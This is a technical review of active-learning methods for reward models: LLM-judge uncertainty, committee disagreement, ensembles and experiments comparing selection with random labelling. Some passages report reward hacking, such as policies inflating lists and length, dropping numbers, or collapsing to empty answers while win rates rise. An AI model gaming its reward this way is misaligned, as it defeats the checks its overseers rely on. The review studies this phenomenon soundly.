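The formulas so far need access to a model's weights or to several models. Many teams have only an AI judge that they call over the internet. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate ambiguity from ignorance using only the judge's answers and the labels a team already has. The paper is a preprint from Composo AI, which sells evaluation of AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the result.

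Lail asks the judge to predict how a group of annotators would label an item, for example 60% "correct" and 40% "wrong". He then treats that prediction as equivalent to $\lambda$ imaginary labels, and calls $\lambda$ its *trust*. If the real labels have counts $c$ and the judge's prediction is $\hat q$, the belief about the group's true shares is a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to one) with parameters $\lambda\hat q + c$. Lail estimates the trust for each item with a small regression fitted to the existing labels. Its inputs include the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes between differently worded prompts, how many labels the item has, and how similar the item is to labelled ones. Ambiguity and ignorance can then be calculated with closed formulas, and the ignorance score is the same mutual information that BALD uses.

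Suppose there are two possible labels, the judge predicts an even split, and its trust is 5. Without any real labels, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, made up of 0.87 bits of ambiguity and 0.13 bits of ignorance. After ten real labels that split five to five, the total is still 1 bit, but ignorance has fallen to 0.05 bits. Ranking by total uncertainty would give the item with no real labels the same priority as the item with ten. In a simulation of items that differed only in how many labels they already had, this ranking missed about a third of the error reduction that the same labels could have achieved.

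In the first experiment with a real judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the results of 100 rolls for each of 500 three-sided dice with known biases. Lail gave the judge a description of each die at one of four levels of detail, from no information to a strong hint, and revealed up to ten rolls. The true ambiguity is the entropy of the die, and the judge's true error is how far its estimate is from the die's actual probabilities. The ambiguity score had a rank correlation of 0.45 with true ambiguity and −0.12 with error. The ignorance score had a rank correlation of 0.08 with true ambiguity and 0.66 with error. Total uncertainty also tracked error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.57. In this experiment the judge predicted an even split whenever it lacked information, so total uncertainty and ignorance ranked the dice in almost the same order.

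The judge's stated confidence did not predict its error. When the judge had no information about a die, its average confidence was 91 out of 100. When it was told only that the die was weighted, its confidence fell to 0.4, although its average error was about the same. With a strong hint, its predictions were almost exactly right, but its confidence was only 15. Selecting the dice with the lowest stated confidence did no better than random selection.

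Lail's second experiment used ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither. Half of each item's labels were for fitting the model and simulating the purchase of new labels, and the other half were for measuring error. Every item started with between zero and ten labels. The error is the sum of the differences between estimated and actual shares, so an estimate of 60/30/10 for an item whose true split is 50/30/20 has an error of 0.2. The judge's average error was 0.46, whereas two halves of the annotators differed by only 0.16. With a budget of 10% of the items, the rules removed the following amounts of error:

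| Rule | Error removed, summed over 311 items |
|---|---|
| Highest ignorance (mutual information) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 |
| Expected benefit of one more label | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, 83% more than ranking by total uncertainty, which did no better than random selection. The 6.8-unit advantage had a 95% interval from 1.7 to 11.9, but it came from an exploratory comparison of several rules and was inconclusive at budgets below 10%. Starting with the items that had the fewest labels did nearly as well as ranking by ignorance, and the 0.7-unit difference was well within the noise. Lail's planned main result compared ranking by the expected benefit of one more label with ranking by total uncertainty, and the advantage of the first could have been zero.

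The near tie arose because the fitted trust was almost the same for every item, at about five labels. The ignorance score therefore depended mostly on how many labels an item already had, which can be counted without a model. This limits what the result means for review queues, where usually no output has a label yet. The counts are then all zero, and Lail shows that entropy and ignorance rank items almost identically when every item has the same amount of evidence. The method could help in such a queue only if it learned that the judge is more reliable on some outputs than others, and so far it has done that only on dice. ChaosNLI's annotators were crowd workers answering short questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with experts.

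### Why reviewers disagree

All these methods classify persistent disagreement as ambiguity, whatever its cause. A team could remove some of these causes, but not by collecting more labels of the same kind.

Unclear guidelines are one cause of ambiguity. Suppose ten pharmacists grade whether an answer about ibuprofen is "complete", and the guidelines don't settle whether a complete answer must mention stomach ulcers. Five accept it and five reject it. Another hundred labels under the same guidelines would probably split the same way, so an ignorance score would fall towards zero and the item would drop out of the queue. But adding one sentence to the guidelines could end the disagreement. Total uncertainty is better for finding such items, which should go to whoever writes the guidelines.

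When reviewers disagree because their values differ, the reward model needs different information, namely who is reviewing. Suppose a user asks whether to tell an elderly parent that an illness is terminal. Half of the reviewers put honesty first and prefer answer 1 in 95% of cases, and the other half put the family's wishes first and prefer it in 5%. Without information about the reviewer, the model can do no better than predict 50%, which is a full bit of ambiguity. Given the reviewer's group, only 0.29 bits remain. The arithmetic is the same as for item B, with groups of reviewers in place of plausible settings of the weights. Recording who gave each label would therefore let the model predict most of this disagreement. If the model gives every answer a single score, someone would still need to decide whose judgment it should follow, and collecting more labels can't settle that.

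Experts can also be wrong. If 95% of the available doctors rely on withdrawn dosage advice, a model trained on their labels becomes confident in the outdated answer. Its total uncertainty falls to 0.29 bits and its ignorance to almost zero, so none of these scores flags the item. If only 60% of the doctors are wrong, the total is 0.97 bits, nearly all of it ambiguity, and a question with a right answer looks like a matter of opinion. A specialist or a current reference work would settle it, but more labels from the same doctors would not. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, and that someone has to check the model against an outside standard, which may be a human expert and can itself be imperfect. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) builds this check into the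 split by adding a separate term for bias.

A reviewer's slips are easier to detect than mistakes that reviewers share. In an appendix, Lail divides ambiguity into variation between annotators and variation in one annotator's own verdicts, and notes that a single label per annotator can't distinguish the two. Asking some reviewers to grade the same item twice can. Reviewers who change their own verdicts may have been careless, or the question may be too hard to judge. If reviewers disagree with each other but each gives the same verdict both times, they hold different views or read the guidelines differently.

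### Is ambiguity ever irreducible?

These cases suggest that ambiguity is irreducible only for a given way of collecting data. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, say that one source of ambiguity is an input that does not contain enough information to determine the label. For example, reviewers who disagree about whether an answer is too technical may all agree once they learn that the user is a nurse.

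Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects after choosing the best action under current beliefs. In their account, how much of it can be reduced depends on the loss function, the learning method, and the policy for gathering data. A team that predicts a numerical score under squared-error loss should measure uncertainty as variance, while a team that predicts probabilities under logarithmic loss should use entropy. The policy matters because collecting more labels under the same guidelines leads to a different final level of uncertainty than rewriting the guidelines. A team that can only collect more labels from the same reviewers can fairly call the uncertainty from persistent disagreement irreducible, but a team that can change the guidelines, the reviewers, or the information they see should investigate the disagreement.

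### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues object to the formula itself. The usual way to represent complete ignorance about an item is to treat every acceptance probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Mutual information is then only 0.28 bits, and the remaining 0.72 bits count as ambiguity. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the answer is certain to be either always accepted or always rejected, with both equally plausible, even though this reflects much more knowledge about the item. The paper concludes that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance.

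This objection matters less than it first seems for choosing the next label. One label settles the always-or-never item, while the other item would need many. Houlsby and colleagues designed BALD to find the most informative next label, and it ranks the two items correctly by that measure. The objection matters more when a team reads a low score as a sign that the model has learned enough to go without expert review.

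A second problem is that the estimate of ambiguity depends on the model's ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks and other models on growing shares of two image collections. The true ambiguity of the images doesn't depend on how many a model has seen, yet the estimate started high and then fell in three of four cases. When they shrank the images to about 3 by 3 pixels, 10% of their original resolution, accuracy collapsed, but most of the models' ignorance scores stayed close to zero. A selection rule based on those scores would have missed images that the models could no longer classify.

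Some researchers replace entropy with variance. For a yes/no label, the total $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ splits into the average of $p(1-p)$, which represents ambiguity, and the variance of $p$ across plausible settings, which represents ignorance. For item B, 0.25 splits into 0.0475 and 0.2025. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses this version, arguing that variance avoids the faults that Wimmer and colleagues found. Variance does fix one of them. Beliefs spread evenly over 0.3–0.7 and over 0.45–0.85 are equally vague, and they have equal variance but different mutual information (0.04 and 0.08 bits). But complete ignorance still scores 0.083, below the 0.25 for the always-or-never case. The same paper, citing Tomov and colleagues, reports that existing estimators of ignorance perform nearly at random when the data contain real ambiguity.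 That would be a serious weakness for preference pairs, because reviewers often disagree about them.

Bickford Smith and colleagues tested how well BALD predicts the reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring. Even in very simple cases that they could calculate exactly, the prediction could be far off when the model had seen little data. They suggest that in some earlier experiments, assuming that *all* the uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate. Yet choosing labels with BALD produced better models than choosing them with total entropy, even though entropy better predicted the long-run reduction in those same experiments. They attribute this to BALD tracking how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the weights, since active learning usually plans only a few labels ahead.

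## Disagreement within a group of reward models

A team that has trained an ensemble of reward models can select items with a simpler score than BALD's mutual information. It can send reviewers the items on which the models differ most, a rule known as *query by committee*.

### From several models to a score

For preference pairs, the rule works in five steps:

1. Reviewers label a first batch of pairs, usually a random one.
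2. Developers train several reward models on these labels and make sure that the models differ in some way. The members may start from different random seeds, learn from different samples of the labels, or share one network and differ only in its final layers, known as output *heads*.
3. Each member predicts, for every unlabelled pair, the probability that a reviewer will prefer answer 1.
4. The developers compute the variance of these predictions and send the pairs with the highest variance to the reviewers.
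5. They retrain all the members with the new labels and go back to step 3.

Suppose a committee of three makes these predictions:

| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.152 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.032 |

Near-tie selection would pick pair A, but selection by committee disagreement picks pair B. Whichever answer the reviewer prefers in pair B, at least one member will have favored the other. If the reviewer prefers answer 1, the training loss on that pair is 2.3 for member 3 and 0.05 for member 1, so training changes member 3 far more.

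This variance is the ignorance term from the variance version of the split. Some developers count votes instead. If a share $p$ of the members favours answer 1, the score is $p(1-p)$. Pairs A and B both divide the committee two to one, so both score 0.22. With three members, the only possible scores are 0 and 0.22.

The variance must be computed from predicted preferences, or from rewards on a common scale. Preference pairs determine only differences in reward, so one member may give two answers rewards of 5 and 4 while another gives them 2 and 1, and both predict the same choices. Anyone who uses the committee to review single outputs could mistake this offset for disagreement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid the problem with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

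### Robots and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a committee of three networks to train simulated robots and Atari players without a programmed reward. The reward was the average of the networks' normalised outputs. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one with the better behaviour, which took them three to five seconds. Each network learned from a random sample of these comparisons, drawn with replacement, which on average leaves out about 37% of them. The software drew ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair shown to contractors, and kept those on which the networks' predictions had the highest variance.

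On the robot tasks, the full method with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time to measure what each contributed, using artificial labels computed from the true reward (700 per robot task and 5,500 per game). One variant kept all three networks but chose the pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues report that selecting pairs by variance did worse than random selection in some tasks. They call the variance a crude approximation and say that an ideal rule would estimate the expected value of the information in each answer.

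The poor results may be partly due to the size of the committee, since a variance computed from three numbers is very imprecise. Reviewer error can't explain them, because the artificial labels contained none.

In another variant, all the comparisons came from the start of training, and the networks learned only part of the true reward. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. A committee can't select examples of behaviour that the policy developed after the pool was collected.

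Saving labels also had little financial value in this project. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of unskilled work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one run cost about $25. Five hours of a specialist's time at $200 an hour would cost $1,000, so a better selection rule would be worth much more when specialists do the labeling.

### Later tests in simulated control

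Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared several committees of reward models on a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. They trained a reward model on a small number of comparisons, used it to score the recordings, and trained a policy on them. They first checked whether popular benchmark tasks could test a reward model. In many of them, a policy trained with every reward set to zero or to a constant did about as well as one trained on the true rewards, so they focused on five tasks where uninformative rewards clearly made the policy worse.

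The table gives the policies' scores, on a scale where a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. The ensembles consist of separately trained networks, while dropout makes a group of models from one network by switching off random parts of it.

| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
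| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 |

Shin and colleagues compared ensemble disagreement with random selection on 16 tasks, and ensemble disagreement scored higher on 14. Eleven of the 16 tasks are weak evidence because the reward makes little difference in them, and three of ensemble disagreement's leads there are smaller than one point. On the other five tasks, ensemble disagreement scored higher on four. The paper's discussion claims all five, but in its results random selection was 21 points ahead on merging traffic. All the scores are averages of only three runs, with labels computed from the true reward.

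Dropout disagreement used the same formula as the ensemble but did worse than random selection on four of the five tasks. So how developers build the committee matters at least as much as the formula.

Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot in which six people each labelled 100 random pairs, and the selection rules then chose from those pairs. Ensemble disagreement again gave the best policy of any rule on the medium maze, with a raw score of 122.6 against 134.6 for the true reward. The participants were teaching the agent to reach a given location, a task that leaves little room for differences of opinion.

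No active variant in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* beat its random counterpart on crowd workers' labels. The paper suggests that the labels mixed different people's preferences, which its methods weren't built to handle, and this may explain the result. None of the methods fitted those labels well, even with random pairs.

With artificial labels, the benefit of selection depended on how each method represented its uncertainty. The researchers had each of five methods choose 60 pairs from a pool of 150,000 by information gain, and measured the area under the log-likelihood curve. Compared with random selection, this raised the area by 0.12 for an ensemble of five networks and lowered it by 0.02 for dropout. The paper's own method, which tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the weights, improved by 0.01, which could be chance. But it learned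 so much more from each label that, judging by these differences, it scored about 0.04 higher with random pairs than the ensemble did with selected ones. When the researchers selected pairs by disagreement instead of information gain, the two best methods did no better than with random selection. The policies trained on the different reward models performed about equally well in the end.

### Why fine-tuned copies agree

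Most of these committees were made up of small networks trained from scratch. For language models, developers usually make every member by *fine-tuning* the same pretrained model, which means training it further on the preference pairs. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving reported negative results with such committees in 2022 and suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause.

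Reward models in a group may share errors because pretraining largely determines which features of a text a model represents, and fine-tuning mostly adjusts how much each feature affects the reward. Suppose three members have learned from the labels to add 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 to the reward for each bullet point. The answers in the labelled pairs differ by only one or two bullet points, so these bonuses have little effect. If the policy then starts writing answers with 20 more bullet points than the alternative, the members predict that 88%, 90% and 92% of reviewers will prefer the longer list.

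Suppose three reward models each predict that about 90% of reviewers will prefer a response with a long list, and their predictions have a variance of about 0.0002. A near-tie with predicted reward gaps of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.0004 in the predicted preference probabilities, so a rule that picks the pair with the highest variance would send the near-tie to a reviewer first. If only 30% of reviewers actually prefer the long list, all three models are wrong by about 60 percentage points, but the variance doesn't reveal the error.

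Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the shared starting point matters. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Within each size, the copies differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times, with different seeds, on each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are consistent with their source. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

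On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. At the largest size, they averaged 69.2% accuracy on the assistant task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. They differed much more when used to pick the best of many outputs. For summaries and assistant answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 candidates more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run gave each other's top choices higher rewards than models from other runs did, which suggests that they shared errors.

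Agreement fell further while the researchers trained a policy on one of the reward models. On the Reddit task, they had pairs of reward models rank five outputs per prompt at regular intervals. The correlation between the rankings dropped most when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs. A committee's disagreement on the original data is therefore a poor guide to its disagreement later, so the selection pool has to include recent outputs from the policy.

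Eisenstein and colleagues also used groups of five as the reward itself. On Reddit summaries, they took the highest-scoring of many candidates and had a larger reward model compare it with an output from the starting policy. With the largest models, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time on average when a single model did the scoring, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied the fine-tuning seed and 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. When a separate language model was the judge, ensembles still won more often than single models, but there was also more evidence of reward hacking.

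Some reward hacks got high scores from every member of the ensemble. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the policy was trained on the ensemble's average reward, about half of its answers were lists. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length. On the consistency task, they became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves fewer claims that can be wrong. The paper explains that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

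The experiments used the ensembles to score outputs, not to choose pairs for labelling. But a committee with the same members would probably have given these lists and long summaries a low priority for review, even though an expert's verdict on them would have been very useful. Pretraining each member separately reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and few teams can afford to pretrain a large language model five times.

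### Many heads on one network

Developers can reduce the computation a committee needs by keeping one language model fixed and training several small heads on top of it. To score 100 answers, ten full reward models need 1,000 passes through a large network, while ten heads sharing one model need 100, plus 1,000 passes through the heads, which take much less computation.

Such a model is a simple case of an *epistemic neural network*. An ordinary reward model computes $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. An epistemic neural network computes $r(x,y\mid z)$, where $z$ is an extra input drawn at random, and each value of $z$ gives a different plausible reward function. With ten heads, $z$ is a number from 1 to 10 that picks the head. The spread of rewards over $z$ measures the uncertainty about the reward function.

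*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) built a group of reward models from ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google model. To keep the networks from becoming too similar, the training loss pulled each one towards its own random starting weights.

The ten heads predicted single labels about as well as one reward model, but they predicted several related labels together much better. Suppose a single model gives answer 1 a 50% chance of being preferred. Its probability that two reviewers both prefer answer 1 is then 25%. If half of the heads predict 5% and the other half 95%, their average is also 50% for one reviewer, but it is 45% for two, because the first reviewer's preference is evidence about which heads are right. A selection rule needs these joint predictions to estimate how informative a label would be.

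### Infomax and double Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways of choosing two answers to a prompt. Passive selection takes two answers directly from the policy. The other three start from 100 answers by Gemini Nano. *Boltzmann exploration* uses a single reward model and draws two answers at random, favoring those with higher rewards. *Infomax* applies query by committee to all 4,950 pairs and picks the pair for which the heads' predicted preferences have the highest variance.

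*Double Thompson sampling* draws one head at random and takes the answer that this head scores highest. It then draws heads until one scores a different answer highest, and uses that as the second answer. If 30 draws don't produce a different answer, it picks the second answer at random.

Here is an example with four answers and two heads:

| Answer | Reward from head 1 | Reward from head 2 |
|---|---|---|
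| A | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| B | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| C | 0 | −2.0 |
| D | −2.0 | 0 |

Infomax picks C and D, because one head gives C an 88% chance of beating D and the other gives it 12%. The variance of these probabilities is 0.145, compared with 0.010 for A and B. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B, because one head rates A highest and the other rates B highest. Both heads rate C and D far below A and B, so labelling C and D does little to identify the best answer to this prompt. It could still improve the reward model's predictions elsewhere, so infomax is the more natural choice for someone who wants every pair ranked correctly.

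In each round of the experiment, each method received 32 random prompts, chose a pair of answers to each, and updated its reward model with the labels. To test each method, the researchers used its reward model to pick the best of 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts, and calculated how often a reviewer would prefer that answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

All three active methods beat passive selection, and double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance of passive selection with 30,000. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax keeps collecting information whether or not it helps to find good answers.

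For one prompt, the reviewer preferred one answer to another 57.5% of the time. Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling both predicted the wrong winner at some point. Double Thompson sampling recovered because its confidence interval still included the correct prediction and it kept collecting relevant labels. Boltzmann exploration had no estimate of its own uncertainty and still predicted the wrong winner after 40,000 labels.

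A reward model simulated the reviewer throughout. It was based on Gemini Pro, a larger model, and trained on Anthropic's human preference data, and it agreed with about 75% of the human choices in test data. Its labels were noisy, and two labels on the same pair matched only 62% of the time on average, roughly what a 75–25 split among reviewers would produce. So the tenfold saving doesn't depend on clean labels. But the simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reward models were built on the same assumption. The same simulation also judged the final answers, so an answer that exploited a flaw in it would have counted as a success.

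Every method used randomly chosen prompts, so the study shows the benefit of choosing among many answers to a given prompt. A team that has only two answers per prompt, and must decide which prompts to send for expert review, can't expect the same saving.

It is also unclear whether the heads can detect errors they share. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that epistemic neural networks may underestimate uncertainty far from the labelled data, as ensembles do. All ten heads used the same Gemini Nano features, and the simulated reviewer came from the same family of models, so the experiment was unlikely to expose shared errors.

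## Does choosing beat random selection in reward-model training?

Researchers who compare selection rules with random selection in language-model training report anything from no gain to a tenfold reduction in labels. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they selected from. Some selected from existing preference pairs, and others from answers that a policy wrote during its own training. The largest gains came from choosing two of many answers to the same prompt.

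### Choosing among pairs that already exist

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) wanted to reduce the human work of judging summaries. An earlier project had trained a good summariser with just under 100,000 comparisons, which at five minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work.

The pool held 92,858 comparisons from that project, each with two summaries of a Reddit post and a recorded human choice. At each step, the software drew 16 comparisons at random and the selection rule picked one to have its label revealed, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The reward models were fine-tuned copies of one language model with 417 million parameters. Each copy had its own randomly initialized final layer and was trained on its own random half of the labels.

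Gleave and Irving tested uncertainty sampling, which picks the items on which copies of the reward model vary most in their predictions, and Thompson sampling, which draws one copy at random and picks the item that copy scores highest. Over five training runs, neither method did significantly better than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of news summaries.

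This test could easily have missed a small gain. Even when trained on the whole pool, the reward model agreed with the human choice only 61.8% of the time (95% interval ±3 points). A rule that reached the same accuracy with a quarter fewer labels would probably have changed the score by less than the noise.

A second experiment gives firmer evidence. Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the true probability of each choice. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and compared each ensemble's disagreement about a pair with its error on that pair. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three ensemble members and highest, at 0.36, with 42. If disagreement and error were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that the pair with the most disagreement out of 16 has an error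 about 0.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 for a pair chosen by a perfect measure of error.

Gleave and Irving, who blame the shared pretraining, think that ensembles of thousands of models might do better.

In simulated control, choosing which pairs to compare beat random selection by a small margin. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on the conflicting preferences of several teachers, and tests the method with and without selection on a simulated running robot. Each simulated teacher compared 300 pairs of clips. The selection rule used entropy to pick the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger, and it stayed ahead of random selection on both teachers' goals, on average over five runs. Clip length mattered more than selection. The robot ended up clearly better with 50-step clips than with 35-step or one-step clips, although the shorter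 clips gave faster progress at first.

Adikari and colleagues kept random selection as their default because it achieved most of the performance without the extra computation. Their pool came from an exploration phase in which the agent sought out unfamiliar situations, so random draws from it were already varied. This probably left less room for a selection rule to improve on them.

### Choosing from the policy's own answers during training

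In online training, the policy writes new answers as it improves, and an annotator compares some of them. Oh and colleagues trained four policies this way with DPO, three with between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. AI judges and reward models supplied the labels. The measure of success was the win rate, or how often the same judge preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's.

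The paper reports results for 27 combinations of dataset, judge and policy, each with three training runs per method. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them and the rule in 10. Random selection did better in all six combinations with a judge from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, by 3 to 19 percentage points. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, the policy trained on randomly selected pairs won 54.7% of comparisons with the starting policy. The policy trained on the rule's pairs won 49.0%, so it was no better than the starting policy by that judge's standard.

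Part of the reason may be how the rule measures a reward gap. DPO has no separate reward model, so the rule uses the policy's *implicit reward*:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta=1$, if training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the gap between them is $\ln 4\approx 1.4$. Before the first update, the two policies are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the rule can't rank pairs by their gaps. Later it favours pairs whose answers training has already pushed apart, and a label on such a pair may mostly confirm what the policy has learned. Oh and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest instead that the policy's own answers are already good training material, whichever ones are selected.

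The win rates need careful interpretation because a policy can win more often while its answers get worse. When Gemma 2B was trained with Beaver, a reward model for safety, its win rate rose from 50% to over 70% after 500 steps. Its answers had averaged 206 characters at the start, but by then all 16 sampled answers were empty.

Oh and colleagues therefore also measured the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. In this Gemma setting, the policy lost 9.6 points on average with random selection and none with the rule. The standard deviation for random selection was 15.9 points over three runs, about what one 28-point collapse and two normal runs would produce. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points six times with random selection and three times with the rule. The rule may prevent some collapses, but nine cases are too few to tell.

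One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy also took about 20 times as long with the selection rule, at 181 seconds instead of 9. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify, which is reasonable when an AI judge supplies cheap labels. Labels from human experts, however, can cost far more than the extra computation. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, whereas a five-minute comparison by a specialist paid $200 an hour costs about $17. The rule would pay for itself if it saved one label in every hundred cycles or so, but in these experiments it saved none.

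### Two opposite accounts of one method

Oh and colleagues took their rule from a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues, which combines the policy's entropy with its confidence about which answer is better. Their version keeps the pairs with the widest gaps. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) credit the same method but describe it as choosing the pairs on which the model is least confident, which are those with narrow gaps. The two descriptions can't both be right, because they select nearly opposite pairs, and the tests gave different results. Anyone who wants to use the method should check its definition in the original paper.

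The version with narrow gaps usually beat random selection. Xu and colleagues trained two policies, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B, on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics questions (WebInstruct). Each policy received 300 labels per round for four rounds from GPT-5, which was given the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

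| Policy and task | Before training | Random selection | Entropy and narrow gaps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, WebInstruct | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 | +8.4 |

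The paper reports no error bars for these results, so the differences of about a point may be noise. The gains of 5 to 8 points seem more reliable, partly because the rule beat random selection by 3 to 8 points in all four rounds of both WebInstruct runs.

Xu and colleagues' method, CoAct, did better than any of these rules, but mostly because it also trains the policy on pairs that the policy labelled itself and on new questions that the policy wrote. On GSM8K with Llama, CoAct reached 43.6%, 9 points above random selection. When Xu and colleagues removed the self-labelled pairs and the new questions, leaving only CoAct's choice of which pairs GPT-5 should label, the policy reached 36.4%. So choosing accounts for about 2 of the 9 points. On WebInstruct, it accounts for about 4 of 6 points, and on MATH for none.

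### Choosing two answers out of many

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the most striking saving. Its method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary training on 200,000. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human reviewers and also judged the trained policies on 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

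The tenfold figure doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. The baseline is *offline* training, in which reviewers compare only answers from the starting policy, and developers then train the reward model and the policy once. Asghari and colleagues' method differs from it in several ways:

- After every 64 labels, it updates both models and collects the next answers from the improved policy.
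- It adds a small positive constant to the signal that trains the policy, which prevents a collapse that the researchers saw in earlier online methods.
- It samples 16 answers to each prompt, and asks for a label on the pair where the 100 heads of its reward model disagree most.

Only the last of these is a selection rule. The right comparison for isolating its effect is with Asghari and colleagues' own online method, which makes the same updates but requests a label on two of the 16 answers picked at random. They report that online learning and the choice of uncertain pairs each brought large gains, but they show the difference between those two methods only as curves and don't state how many labels choosing saves.

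The paper's examples suggest why choosing pairs reduces the number of labels needed. One prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The heads disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral." Suppose 12 of 16 answers mean "positive" and 4 mean "neutral". A random pair then has a 60% chance of containing two answers with the same meaning, and a label on such a pair teaches the reward model almost nothing about the question. A rule that always picks one of each gets two and a half times as many useful labels from the same number of comparisons. Following this rule only requires detecting that the answers differ, which is easier than finding where the reward model is wrong.

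Asghari and colleagues observed a tenfold saving in simulation and also project a thousandfold saving at one million labels. They fitted the curve $1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to each method's win rates, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants, and extended both curves. The thousandfold figure is therefore a guess about the shape of the curves beyond the data. It requires the offline curve to hold up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the size of the experiment. It also assumes that neither method's win rate levels off below 100%, because the formula approaches 100% for every positive $b$.

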